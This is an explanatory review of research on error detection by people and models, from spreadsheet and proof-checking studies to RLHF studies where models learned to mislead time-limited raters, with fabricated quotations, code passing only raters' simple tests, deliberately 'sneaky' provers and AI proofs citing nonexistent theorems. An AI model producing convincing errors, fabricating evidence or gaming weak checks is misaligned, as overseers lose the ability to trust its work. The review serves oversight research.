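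The gap between solving problems and finding mistakes was clearest in a version of Qwen2.5 trained specially in mathematics. It solved 83% of the problems but found the first mistake in only 45% of the solutions, and in 30% when it had a correct solution to compare. When Srivatsa and colleagues asked it to write a corrected version of the student's work, it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right answer. The undergraduates in the classroom trial showed a milder version of this gap. They could presumably have solved nearly all the problems, yet those reading ordinary text accepted between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions.

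Planted errors may also be easier to find than other mistakes. The earlier GPT-4 located the faulty step in 84% of Li and colleagues' GSM8K cases, while the newer GPT-4o scored 54.5% on the supposed student solutions, which answer problems from the same collection. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 had written the planted errors, and Srivatsa and colleagues asked for the step number alone, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing. But if the difference is real and applies to people too, the classroom trial overstates how well students would find ordinary errors, which may not be single or clearly defined.

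The type of mistake also affected whether the models placed it too early or too late. Srivatsa and colleagues found no clear tendency either way for calculation and unit errors. For extra or missing quantities, the models tended to choose a step slightly before the mistake. When the writer had misunderstood the question, they tended to choose a step well after it. A misreading at the start can produce several lines that follow sensibly from one another, so the mistake may become visible only when a later result conflicts with the question.

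People might blame later steps for the same reason. If they do, a rater who runs out of time before reaching those steps would accept the solution. The students in the classroom trial typed a step number for every solution they rejected, so their answers could show whether people blame later steps, but Zhou and colleagues report only how often the numbers were right.

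## How people find errors in calculations, spreadsheets and proofs

Zhou and colleagues did not test which kinds of error their students missed most. Decades earlier, researchers had compared how often different kinds were missed by students solving statistics problems, office workers inspecting spreadsheets and mathematicians judging proofs. The earlier results suggest that people catch wrong calculations more easily than wrong methods, and that missing steps are often the hardest to notice.

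### Catching one's own mistakes

In 1984 the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood published a study of the errors students made, and the ones they noticed, while solving statistics problems. The students made 327 errors, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008).

| Kind of error | Share of errors made | Caught by the student | Share of errors left |
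|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Solution method | 25%, with the row below | 48% | 40%, with the row below |
| Higher-level mathematics | See above | 25% | See above |
| Skipped step | 9% | 0% | 29% |

Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors, or about 29 of 327, and the students caught none of them. The students caught more than two-thirds of all errors, which left about 100, so skipped steps made up about 29% of those remaining. Execution errors were nearly seven times as common to begin with, but the students caught so many that these errors made up about the same share of what remained.

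With only 29 skipped steps in the sample, students could have noticed none of them even if they notice as many as one in ten. The rate is still clearly far below the 83% for execution errors.

These students were checking their own work. A student who leaves out a step presumably has a plan that doesn't include it, so comparing the work with the plan won't reveal the omission. Someone else might have a plan that includes the step. But a student who writes 110 for 45 + 90 has just done the sum and may notice the slip at once, whereas a reader would first have to decide to do the sum. Allwood's figures may therefore understate how well a stranger would spot skipped steps and overstate how well one would spot bad arithmetic.

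Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while solving two problems and told ten people to check each step after finishing it. The solvers detected 25 of their 56 errors, about half of them errors of computation. Most often, they noticed an error because a calculation had given an extreme result. Looking for extreme results would not have helped with the believable wrong answers in the sneaky solutions about exams and firewood.

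### An omission in a simple word problem

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) gave 72 business students a problem not much harder than those in GSM8K. They had to build a spreadsheet to calculate a bid for a wall, in either brick or lava rock. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour per person, with 20% added for benefits. The wall would contain 240 cubic feet of material, at $2 per cubic foot for brick, and the bid had to include a 30% profit margin.

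The students made only 30 errors. Of these, 17 were omissions, and in 11 of the omissions the student forgot that the crew had two people.

| Line | Correct | Crew size forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 48 | 24 |
| Labor with benefits | $576 | $288 |
| Labor and brick | $1,056 | $768 |
| Bid | $1,373 | $998 |

Three eight-hour days do make 24 hours, every later calculation in the right-hand column is correct, and a bid of $998 doesn't look absurd. To find the error, a checker has to go back to the question and notice that one of its numbers is missing from the working.

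Panko first suggested, as an idea for future experiments, that the long sentence about the crew had overloaded the students' memories. Later, in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), he treated overload as the explanation. Overload could explain the errors, but so could careless reading, and nobody in the experiment varied the wording to find out which it was.

Most of the students then had a chance to correct their own spreadsheets, after 20 minutes of instruction on how to do so. Of the 19 whose spreadsheets were wrong, only three found and fixed their errors. None of the students with correct spreadsheets changed anything, but this is weak evidence of careful checking, because students who simply trusted their own work would also have left it alone.

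Three out of 19 is 16%, well below the success rates in experiments where people checked other people's spreadsheets. Panko suspected that whatever leads someone to make an error also stops them from seeing it. The evidence is mixed. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007), he notes that research on proofreading does not show that people are worse at checking their own writing, but that they do have trouble recognising their own omissions and misreadings.

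### Inspecting someone else's spreadsheet

Like OpenAI's raters, spreadsheet inspectors look for errors in work they did not write. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, planted up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets. Thirty certified public accountants and 30 business students found only about 55% of the errors, although the researchers described them as simple and conspicuous. The accountants were better at finding errors that involved accounting. People with spreadsheet experience worked faster than novices but found no more of the errors in formulas.

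In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 business students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and found about half. Those who worked on paper found more than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers. Perhaps they did not check the formulas, though the result doesn't prove this.

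Panko reports that people found an average of 60% of individual errors across nine such experiments, which had more than 1,000 participants in total. At that rate, a checker would have a 40% chance of accepting a solution with a single flaw.

### Which spreadsheet errors people miss

Spreadsheet researchers usually divide errors into mechanical errors (such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell), logic errors (wrong formulas) and omissions. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that detection rates approach 90% only for mechanical errors in short formulas, and describes the rates for logic errors, omissions and mechanical errors in long formulas as "far lower". In a later review of error types, Panko reports that inspectors in a 1999 experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors.

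The most detailed figures come from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis, which Aurigemma and Panko (2010) describe in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with an average of nearly seven years' experience, to find them. On average, they found 37% of the errors.

| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
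|---|---|
| Leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Covers the wrong range of cells | 57% |
| Has the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% |
| Adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Has a typing error in the data | 32% |
| Adds up values that should not be added | 17% |
| Stores a number as text | 15% |

People found the omitted variable more often than any other error, which is the opposite of what Allwood's results would suggest. One possible reason is that a number left out of a formula can still be visible elsewhere on the sheet, so an inspector may wonder where it is used and discover that it isn't. In the wall problem, a student who forgot the size of the crew may never have entered the 2 at all, and that kind of omission leaves no such clue in the spreadsheet.

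Tests of software offer some support for this explanation. *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) compared programs that search spreadsheets for errors and found that they did far worse on omissions than on any other type. The programs that did find omissions relied on clues such as cells that no formula used. A program given only the spreadsheet has no record of what the writer was asked to include. A person who has the original question can find omissions that software is bound to miss, though finding them is still difficult.

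Planted errors may differ from natural ones, because people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define. Aurigemma and Panko therefore gave students spreadsheets that other students had built from a word description and that still contained the builders' own mistakes. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is close to the usual result with planted errors. They found 48% of planning errors, where the builder had the wrong idea, and 69% of execution errors, where the idea was right but the entry was wrong.

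That difference is in the same direction as Allwood's, but it could be due to chance because there were only 16 execution errors. The report of the experiment is also inconsistent. It gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another, and its two categories add up to all 97 errors even though four reportedly could not be classified. The 84% share of planning errors is probably more informative, and it fits with the small share of calculation errors in Srivatsa and colleagues' collection of wrong solutions.

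### More people and more time

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups reported 83%. The groups did better only by combining what their members had already found, since no group found a new error during its meeting. One group left out an error that a member had found alone.

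If all the errors were equally hard to find and the three members worked independently, all three would miss an error about 5% of the time (0.37³), so the groups should have reported 95% of them. They reported 83% because some errors were hard for everyone. Adding people helps most with errors of medium difficulty. If 90% of individuals find an error, more inspectors can add little. Three independent inspectors would raise the chance of finding an error from 30% to 66%, but a 5% chance would rise to only 14%.

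Panko and Halverson, in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, compared people building spreadsheets alone, in pairs and in groups of four. Groups were best at reducing omissions and errors that are obvious once someone points them out. They were not good at reducing "Cassandra errors", where one member may give a correct warning that the others ignore. So people can notice omissions, at least when several of them work from the same question.

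Time also seems to matter. The students in the 1999 experiment had to spend 45 minutes on their individual inspection, even if they wanted to stop, and found 63% of the errors. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports that another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52%. Panko doesn't say that he assigned students to the groups at random, so the extra 13 minutes may not explain the whole difference. The result does show that people stop checking well before they have found everything.

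In studies of computer programmers, those who read code faster also found fewer errors. In one set of inspections that Panko cites, programmers reading 150 lines of code an hour found errors in 3.7% of lines, while those reading 750 lines an hour found errors in 0.8%. No errors were planted in the code, and programmers may read faster when code is simple and has fewer mistakes, so the true effect of speed is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

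### Judging whether a proof is valid

A proof is more like a worked solution than a spreadsheet is, because a reader has to follow an argument from line to line. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates studying mathematics to judge four students' arguments meant to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one of the arguments proved it.

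At first, 46% of the eight students' judgments were right. Since three of the four arguments were invalid, rejecting all four would have scored 75%, so the students must have accepted many bad arguments. By the end of the interviews, in which they reread and discussed the arguments, 81% of their judgments were right. Nobody had taught them the answers, so rereading and reflection probably helped, although the sample is too small to say by how much.

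One of the invalid arguments in effect proved the converse. It took *n* to be 3*m* and showed that *n*² = 9*m*² is a multiple of 3. The algebra is correct, but it starts from what the argument was supposed to prove. Selden and Selden concluded that students tended to focus on surface features, such as the algebra, and paid too little attention to whether the whole argument proved the theorem. A rater who multiplies 3 by 5 and accepts 15 as Shawna's age makes a similar mistake.

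Selden and Selden inferred this from what students said. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, measured it more directly by recording the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were trying to work out why each line followed from the one before. The recordings don't show that looking at formulas caused anyone to miss an error.

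Experts do not always agree about what counts as an error. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short calculus proof that the integral of 1/*x* is the natural logarithm. The proof takes the standard formula for integrating other powers of *x* and lets the power approach −1. It assumes, without justification, that taking the limit before integrating gives the same result as taking it afterward. About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid, and the rest judged it invalid.

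Most of those who had accepted the proof did not change their minds after seeing an objection from other mathematicians, so they thought the proof was acceptable without the missing justification and had not simply overlooked the gap. Whether a missing step is an error can depend on what a reader is willing to fill in, a problem that also affects referees of AI-written proofs. This problem should be rarer in school mathematics, where leaving out a step such as doubling the hours for a crew of two changes the answer.

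### Why checkers miss errors

The studies provide good evidence that detection rates are low for some omissions, but weaker evidence of why. The usual explanation is that a missing step, unlike a wrong number, leaves nothing to see, so to notice it the reader needs an idea of what the solution should contain, either from the question or from solving the problem. The failure of the software and the omitted variable in Anderson's spreadsheet both fit this explanation, but none of these experiments tested it. A direct test would give people the same omission with and without a visible clue, such as an unused number in the working.

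Readers may also miss errors because they trust the writer. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found that students and mathematicians sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name. They proposed that the name matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument. If so, it would matter more to hurried readers, who are unsure more often, but the experiments measured persuasion and did not test whether the name made people miss more errors.

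Checkers also overestimate how well they have done, as the students in Panko's 1999 experiment did when they inspected the spreadsheet working alone. Panko argues that people know which errors they have found but not how many remain, so each success makes them feel that they are good at checking. The experiment measured the overconfidence, but this explanation is an interpretation based on general research about attention and thinking.

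Many people check a spreadsheet by asking whether its results look reasonable, but Panko found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or even catches the most serious ones. Allwood and Montgomery's solvers did catch errors by noticing extreme values, so the method can work when a mistake makes the result absurd, but it would not have caught the missing crew member.

### Applying this to a solution read in 45 seconds

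None of these studies used the task that OpenAI gave its raters. A spreadsheet program does its own arithmetic, so an inspector never has to check whether 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25. The near-90% detection rate for mechanical errors covers mistakes in typing and pointing, not in division. Allwood's 83% does cover wrong calculations, but the people who caught them had just done the calculations themselves. The older research therefore offers little guidance on the kind of error in the paint solution.

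The evidence on omissions applies better to raters. A GSM8K problem is only a few sentences long, and a rater sees it with the solution, so the rater doesn't have to guess what the solution should include. But the students bidding for the wall also had a short problem in front of them, and 11 out of 72 forgot the crew. Raters might do better because they read a finished solution instead of writing one, or worse because the solution draws their attention away from the missing number. Researchers could test this by showing people, under a time limit, solutions such as the wrong answer of 126 library books, which leaves out yesterday's 42.

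Code inspectors and solution raters differ most in how much time they have. Panko recommends inspecting code at 100 to 200 lines an hour, or 18 to 36 seconds a line. A rater who reads a six-step solution in 45 seconds has 7.5 seconds for each step, including the time needed to read the question. A step in a school problem is usually simpler than a line of code, so the two speeds aren't strictly comparable.

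Time pressure probably makes some kinds of error harder to find than others. A checker can redo 45 + 90 in a second or two without reading any other line. Comparing the solution with the question requires reading both, and Selden and Selden's students improved at judging whole arguments only after going back over them. A time limit should therefore most reduce people's ability to find omissions, misreadings and errors in long divisions. This is a prediction from studies of other tasks. To test it, researchers would have to plant one error of each kind in otherwise identical solutions and vary how long people have to read them.

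## Misleading solutions that nobody planted

The sneaky prover was instructed to mislead and rewarded for wrong answers that looked right. Commercial models normally have neither such instructions nor such rewards, but training on ratings from people who overlook errors could still teach a model to make its mistakes convincing. This could happen even though nobody wanted it and the model has nothing that amounts to an intention to deceive. A reader with only a minute to check the solution could be misled just as easily.

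### Training on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of responses, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to write responses that the second rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between a response's correctness, the approval of a person with limited time, and the automatic score used in training. If raters reward rhetoric, the automatic score probably will too, and the model will learn to use rhetoric.

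They tested this on two tasks, neither of them mathematical. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program for a difficult problem, and ten students who knew the language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Unlike OpenAI's raters, both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Neither group knew whether a response came from before or after the training.

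| Task and training reward | False acceptances before | False acceptances after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the rises in false acceptances as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases. After the model was trained with the first reward, readers choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

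The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, yet people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. A developer who looked only at approval rates would have concluded that the models had improved.

The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each task. If each question had one verdict at each stage, a rise of more than about 13 points would be hard to attribute to chance, and all three rises are larger. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten people. Nine of them made more errors after the training, with *p* = 0.049 for the average increase.

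The programming reward also did not come from human ratings. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The reward is a reasonable stand-in, but it builds the raters' shortcut of writing only a few simple tests into the training. The reading results are closer to ordinary practice, especially those with the second reward, which came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses.

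In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, and the answers improved while false acceptances rose far less. The problem therefore seems to come from the gap between the reward and true correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. This can be compatible with OpenAI's trial, in which correctness-only training made solutions harder to judge, because a solution can become harder to follow without its errors becoming more persuasive. In the reading task, the arguments from Wen and colleagues' run were generally unconvincing, and many people answered that they were unsure, which the researchers counted as not accepting.

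### How the readers were misled

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the evidence looked more relevant. One argument about academic publishing included a fabricated quotation with figures for the gain to the British economy, and a reader accepted the wrong answer because of those figures.

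The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first test. In one case, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, but rejected the earlier program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separately named parts, so raters found it harder to read and relied more on testing. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before the training, and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

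A mathematics rater who redoes the last two lines of the paint solution is also running a couple of simple tests. Training on that rater's approval would reward solutions whose last two lines are right, and would not discourage a false quotient further up. This seems likely from the programming result, but Wen and colleagues did not test it.

Intent may make little difference to the reader, but it could matter for detecting misleading work automatically. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that looks at a model's internal activity, to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. Given a flawed program and a sound one, the probe rated the flawed one as more likely to be flawed 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues tuned a similar probe for their own trained model and found it little better than guessing. They tested one method on one model,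 so the result doesn't prove that deliberate and unintended misleading work always differ internally. But a detector that recognises the sneaky prover's "dishonest mode" could easily miss convincing errors from ordinary training.

### Measuring whether the working helps

A reader who accepts a wrong solution might have accepted the bare answer too, in which case the working did no extra harm. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a measure that accounts for this. A baseline rater sees only the problem and the final answer, and a second rater also sees the working. The researchers sort the responses into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the baseline rater judged it correctly. The measure is the average, across the four groups, of the share that the second rater judges correctly.

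These invented figures are for a model that gets 90 of 100 problems right.

| Final answer | Baseline rater | Responses | Correct verdicts with the working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Right | Rejects | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Wrong | Rejects | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Wrong | Accepts | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The rater with the working judges 88 of the 100 responses correctly, but the balanced score is only (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.64. Someone who accepted everything would be right 90 times but score only 0.5. Because the four groups are weighted equally, five responses can count as much as eighty, which makes the score unstable when wrong answers are rare.

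### Students with and without the working

For the human study, the researchers chose 40 responses to problems from MATH500, a collection of competition mathematics. Half had the right answer. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether the responses were correct, with up to four minutes for each problem and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the working.

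Each figure represents 152 verdicts, so the difference is only four verdicts, which could easily be due to chance and isn't evidence that the working misled the students. The result does suggest that the working helped them very little, perhaps because students who can solve a problem in a few minutes do not need to read someone else's solution. Neither the OpenAI trial nor the classroom trial with planted errors included a group that saw only answers, so it is unclear how much of the raters' success in either trial came from reading the solutions.

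In the rest of the study, three small commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, replace people as raters. The researchers compared the models' ratings with the students' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *q* is the rate expected by chance. With the working shown, kappa was 0.50. If the models and the students each accept about half the responses, *q* is about 0.5, so a kappa of 0.50 means that they agree on about 75% of responses. This agreement is better described as moderate, though the abstract calls it high.

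Even moderate agreement between the model raters and the students could come mostly from both usually being right. The model raters were right 84.8% of the time with the working, and the students 80.9%. If their mistakes were independent and equally common on right and wrong answers, both would be right on 68.6% of responses and both wrong on 2.9%. They would then agree on 71.5% of responses, which gives a kappa of 0.43. The human study therefore provides little evidence that the model raters miss the same errors as people, although the study's conclusions about human readers depend on the two missing the same errors.

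### Preference training and convincing errors

The researchers followed two small open models through their training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example responses. In preference training, it learns to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. The table shows the results on GSM8K for one of the models, Tulu 3.1. The two middle columns give the share of wrong answers that the model raters caught when they saw the working.

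| Stage | Right answers | Caught, where the baseline rater accepted | Caught, where the baseline rater rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.737 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

Wrong answers that had already fooled the baseline rater are the hardest to catch. The model raters caught 71.7% of them before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes signs that would have revealed an error.

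The study covers two models and four collections of questions, and this drop is the largest in its eight comparisons. In the other seven, the share of hard-to-catch errors that raters caught fell five times, by 0.01 to 0.07, and rose slightly twice. The results are more consistent for wrong answers that the baseline rater had rejected, with raters catching fewer of these after preference training in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.06. A small decline in error detection is therefore more credible than the drop of more than 11 points.

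The larger figure calls for caution for other reasons too. Wrong answers fell from 34% to 18% of the model's responses, and those that remained probably came from harder problems. The same bias could also have affected OpenAI's main campaign. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because the final model was even more accurate and raters caught more of its hard-to-catch errors. The figure also varies within the study. For the final Tulu model on GSM8K, the researchers report 0.656 in this comparison, 0.506 in another and 0.424 in a third, a spread twice as large as the drop.

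The balanced score on GSM8K rose from 0.737 to 0.839 between the first stage of training and the last, so training did not make the responses less checkable overall. The score rose because raters became much better at recognising right answers, although they became worse at detecting wrong ones.

The study also compares seven finished models and finds that the more accurate ones tend to have lower balanced scores. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 gets 75.4% of the problems right and scores 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 gets 95.9% right and scores 0.569. Llama 4 Maverick is one exception. On MATH500, it gets 90.3% right and has the highest balanced score, 0.833.

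The GSM8K comparison has a more serious problem. It uses 200 questions, so DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers amount to about eight questions' worth, and these determine half of its score. Some may not be mistakes, since Vendrow and colleagues estimated that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty, more than the 4.1% that DeepSeek-V3 gets wrong. A rater who accepts a sensible answer to a badly written question is counted as having missed an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the wrong answers when the model is better. The trend may be real, but it needs testing on questions that someone has checked for faults.

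### Model readers given corrupted reasoning

If models are to stand in for human readers, it matters how easily bad reasoning sways them. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, using errors that models planted in their own solutions. Each of four "senders" solved a problem, then rewrote its solution with one fatal error and no final answer. Seven "receivers" then answered the same problem, given the corrupted solution.

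Their measure, deceptiveness, is the share of problems that the receiver gets wrong after reading the corrupted solution. It counts only problems that the receiver gets right on its own and that all four senders also solve. On GSM8K it averaged 49.2%, so bad reasoning overturned about half the correct answers. The averages for the four senders average out to only 41%, although both figures should cover the same 28 pairs of models, so the result can't be stated more precisely than "about half".

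The measure does not show how often receivers accepted a flawed solution as valid, because none of them had to say whether it was. The prompt gave the solution under the heading "Logic" and asked for the final answer "using the logic provided", so a receiver that noticed the error but followed the instructions would still count as deceived. About a quarter of the corrupted solutions in a checked sample were incoherent, so some receivers may have been confused rather than persuaded. The weakest receiver could solve only 40 of the 833 problems alone, perhaps some of them by luck.

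The sender made a large difference. Solutions from Phi-4-Reasoning overturned 77% of correct answers, and those from DeepSeek-R1 only 15%, mainly because DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct solution instead of a corrupted one. A larger receiver wasn't necessarily safer. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave up 27% of its correct answers, and a Llama model five times its size gave up 36%. Aggarwal and colleagues say their results do not show deception arising by itself, because they had told the models to deceive.

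### Expert referees and research proofs

Research proofs provide evidence about expert readers who have more than a few minutes. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten research problems to four AI systems built on commercial models. Mathematicians had solved the problems but not published their proofs. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 submissions. Thirty experts met in June 2026 to referee them. Two or three experts refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it.

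The editors judged 17 submissions correct or needing only minor revision. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some submissions claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result.

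This pattern is bad for anyone who checks by sampling. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and only the hardest is wrong. A reader who checks five steps at random has a 75% chance of missing the error and seeing only careful, correct steps. It is better to go straight to the hardest step, but a reader has to know the subject to recognise it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which worked without any extra software, produced several examples:

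- On a problem about random processes, it had to show that a process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It correctly proved that such a distribution exists, which is the easier part. It then cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting point, when it applies only to almost every one. The submission had itself called this the "key point". The editors thought the error would be hard for a non-expert to find.
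- On a problem in combinatorial geometry, it wrote clearly and at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. The paragraph cited several important works in the field that had no bearing on the claim.
- On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, it quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. It attributed this to a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The rest of the proof followed easily.

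The error about starting points resembles the false quotient in the paint solution, because the work around it is sound and a small change makes the conclusion seem to follow. The vague paragraph is an omission, the kind of error that Allwood's students never caught in their own work. The invented theorem differs from both because a reader could check every inference in the proof, find nothing wrong, and discover the invention only by looking up the paper.

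This can all happen without any intention to mislead. A system that can do the routine parts but not the hard one will write more about what it can do. The instructions may have made this worse by telling ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, which left little room to report a gap. Two of the other systems called the same model through their own software, and some of their submissions identified what was missing. In one, the system wrote that it had not established the main result. The comparison is only suggestive, because those systems differed in much more than their instructions.

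Abouzaid and colleagues report the flaws that referees caught, but they can't say how many the referees missed, because no answer key exists for a new proof. A single unsupported claim can create a lot of work for referees. In one submission, the system presented a claim as known, but it turned out not to be in the literature. The referees spent a long time on it and decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

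The strongest systems did better in a later round, which had new problems and different scoring. First Proof (2026), the foundation that runs these tests, reported in October that the best system had solved nine problems out of ten. Reviewers still gave a third of that system's solutions negative average scores for exposition. The new scores run from −1 to 1, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they cannot find a proof. One system, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Under this rule, a wrong proof can score lower than no submission, but only if the referees notice the error.

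## Ways to make flaws easier to see

Readers may find more flaws if they have more time or if developers change what they read. Checkability training changes the model that writes the solutions. Other researchers leave that model unchanged and either rewrite its solutions afterwards or train a second model to point out errors. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from tests with models as the readers.

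### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the model it started from and about as legible, but it was less accurate than the correctness-only prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover, which would mean the helpful prover gets twice as many problems wrong.

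Kirchner and colleagues doubt that legibility has to reduce accuracy this much, and say their measurement may be "overly pessimistic". Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and explain it, so pressure to write checkable text may have interfered with the solving. They suggest training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its rough working into a proof that people can follow. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the working, which they fear could teach a model to hide its intentions.

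The comparison has another weakness. The correctness-only prover's solutions became harder to read as training went on, so the team could have stopped earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop, but stopping early might have given as good a compromise as checkability training, with much less work.

### A second model to explain the answer

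Kim and Lee built a version of the two-model system. They first trained a solver for correctness, then kept it fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. A verifier scores the rewritten solutions, and the rounds alternate as in the OpenAI training.

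They prove a counterpart of Theorem 1 for this game. At an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first, the translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier accepts the translator's versions of solutions with right answers and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The guarantee therefore doesn't make the solver more accurate, but when the solver is wrong, the user should get a solution that the verifier rejects. The proof again assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

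In training, the translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that breaks its role gets a reward of −2. The table uses four invented scores to show the rewards for versions that fit their role.

| Rescaled score | Sneaky translator | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
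| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last column penalises the faithful translator for making a wrong answer convincing, but the penalty is too small to work properly. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so any version above the average loses less than any version below it. The translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average, and a version that exposed the solver's mistake would earn −2.

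The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from their version of the OpenAI game | 22.3% |

The translator reduced accuracy by about one problem in 1,024. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt includes the solver's answer and requires the translator to end with it. The 22.3% may also be unfair to the original method. It implies an accuracy loss of nearly 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in the OpenAI study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the loss.

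The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and they list human evaluation as future work.

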